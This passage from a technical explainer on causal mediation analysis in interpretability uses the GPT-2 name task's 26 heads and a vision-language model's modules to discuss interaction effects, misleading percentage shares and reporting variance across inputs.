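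Removing a group of components can also have a smaller effect than removing only some of them. In the task with names, removing the 26 heads known to perform it lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 26 heads would therefore account for 129% of the effect of all the heads. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the 26 are intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the 26 are removed.

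Testing every combination of 144 heads is impossible, but three groups, such as the image encoder, the text encoder and the fusion module, have only eight combinations. If one group feeds another, the researcher has to state whether the later group could change in response or was held at its reference state.

Percentages are best avoided when the interaction is large compared with the total effect. In the first section's banana table, the question's total effect was −1, the total indirect effect was −3 and the pure indirect effect was 0.5. The fused information would therefore account for either 300% or −50% of the effect. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* advises against percentages when they fall below 0 or above 100, and when the effects are too small to matter, because a large share of a tiny effect looks important. There is no standard limit for the interaction,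 but a percentage is hard to defend if restoring and removing lead to different conclusions.

Finally, large interactions can cancel out across images and leave a small average. In the GPT-2 experiment, for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoring effect across sentences was larger than the absolute value of its mean. Researchers should therefore calculate the interaction for each image and question, and report its spread along with its average.
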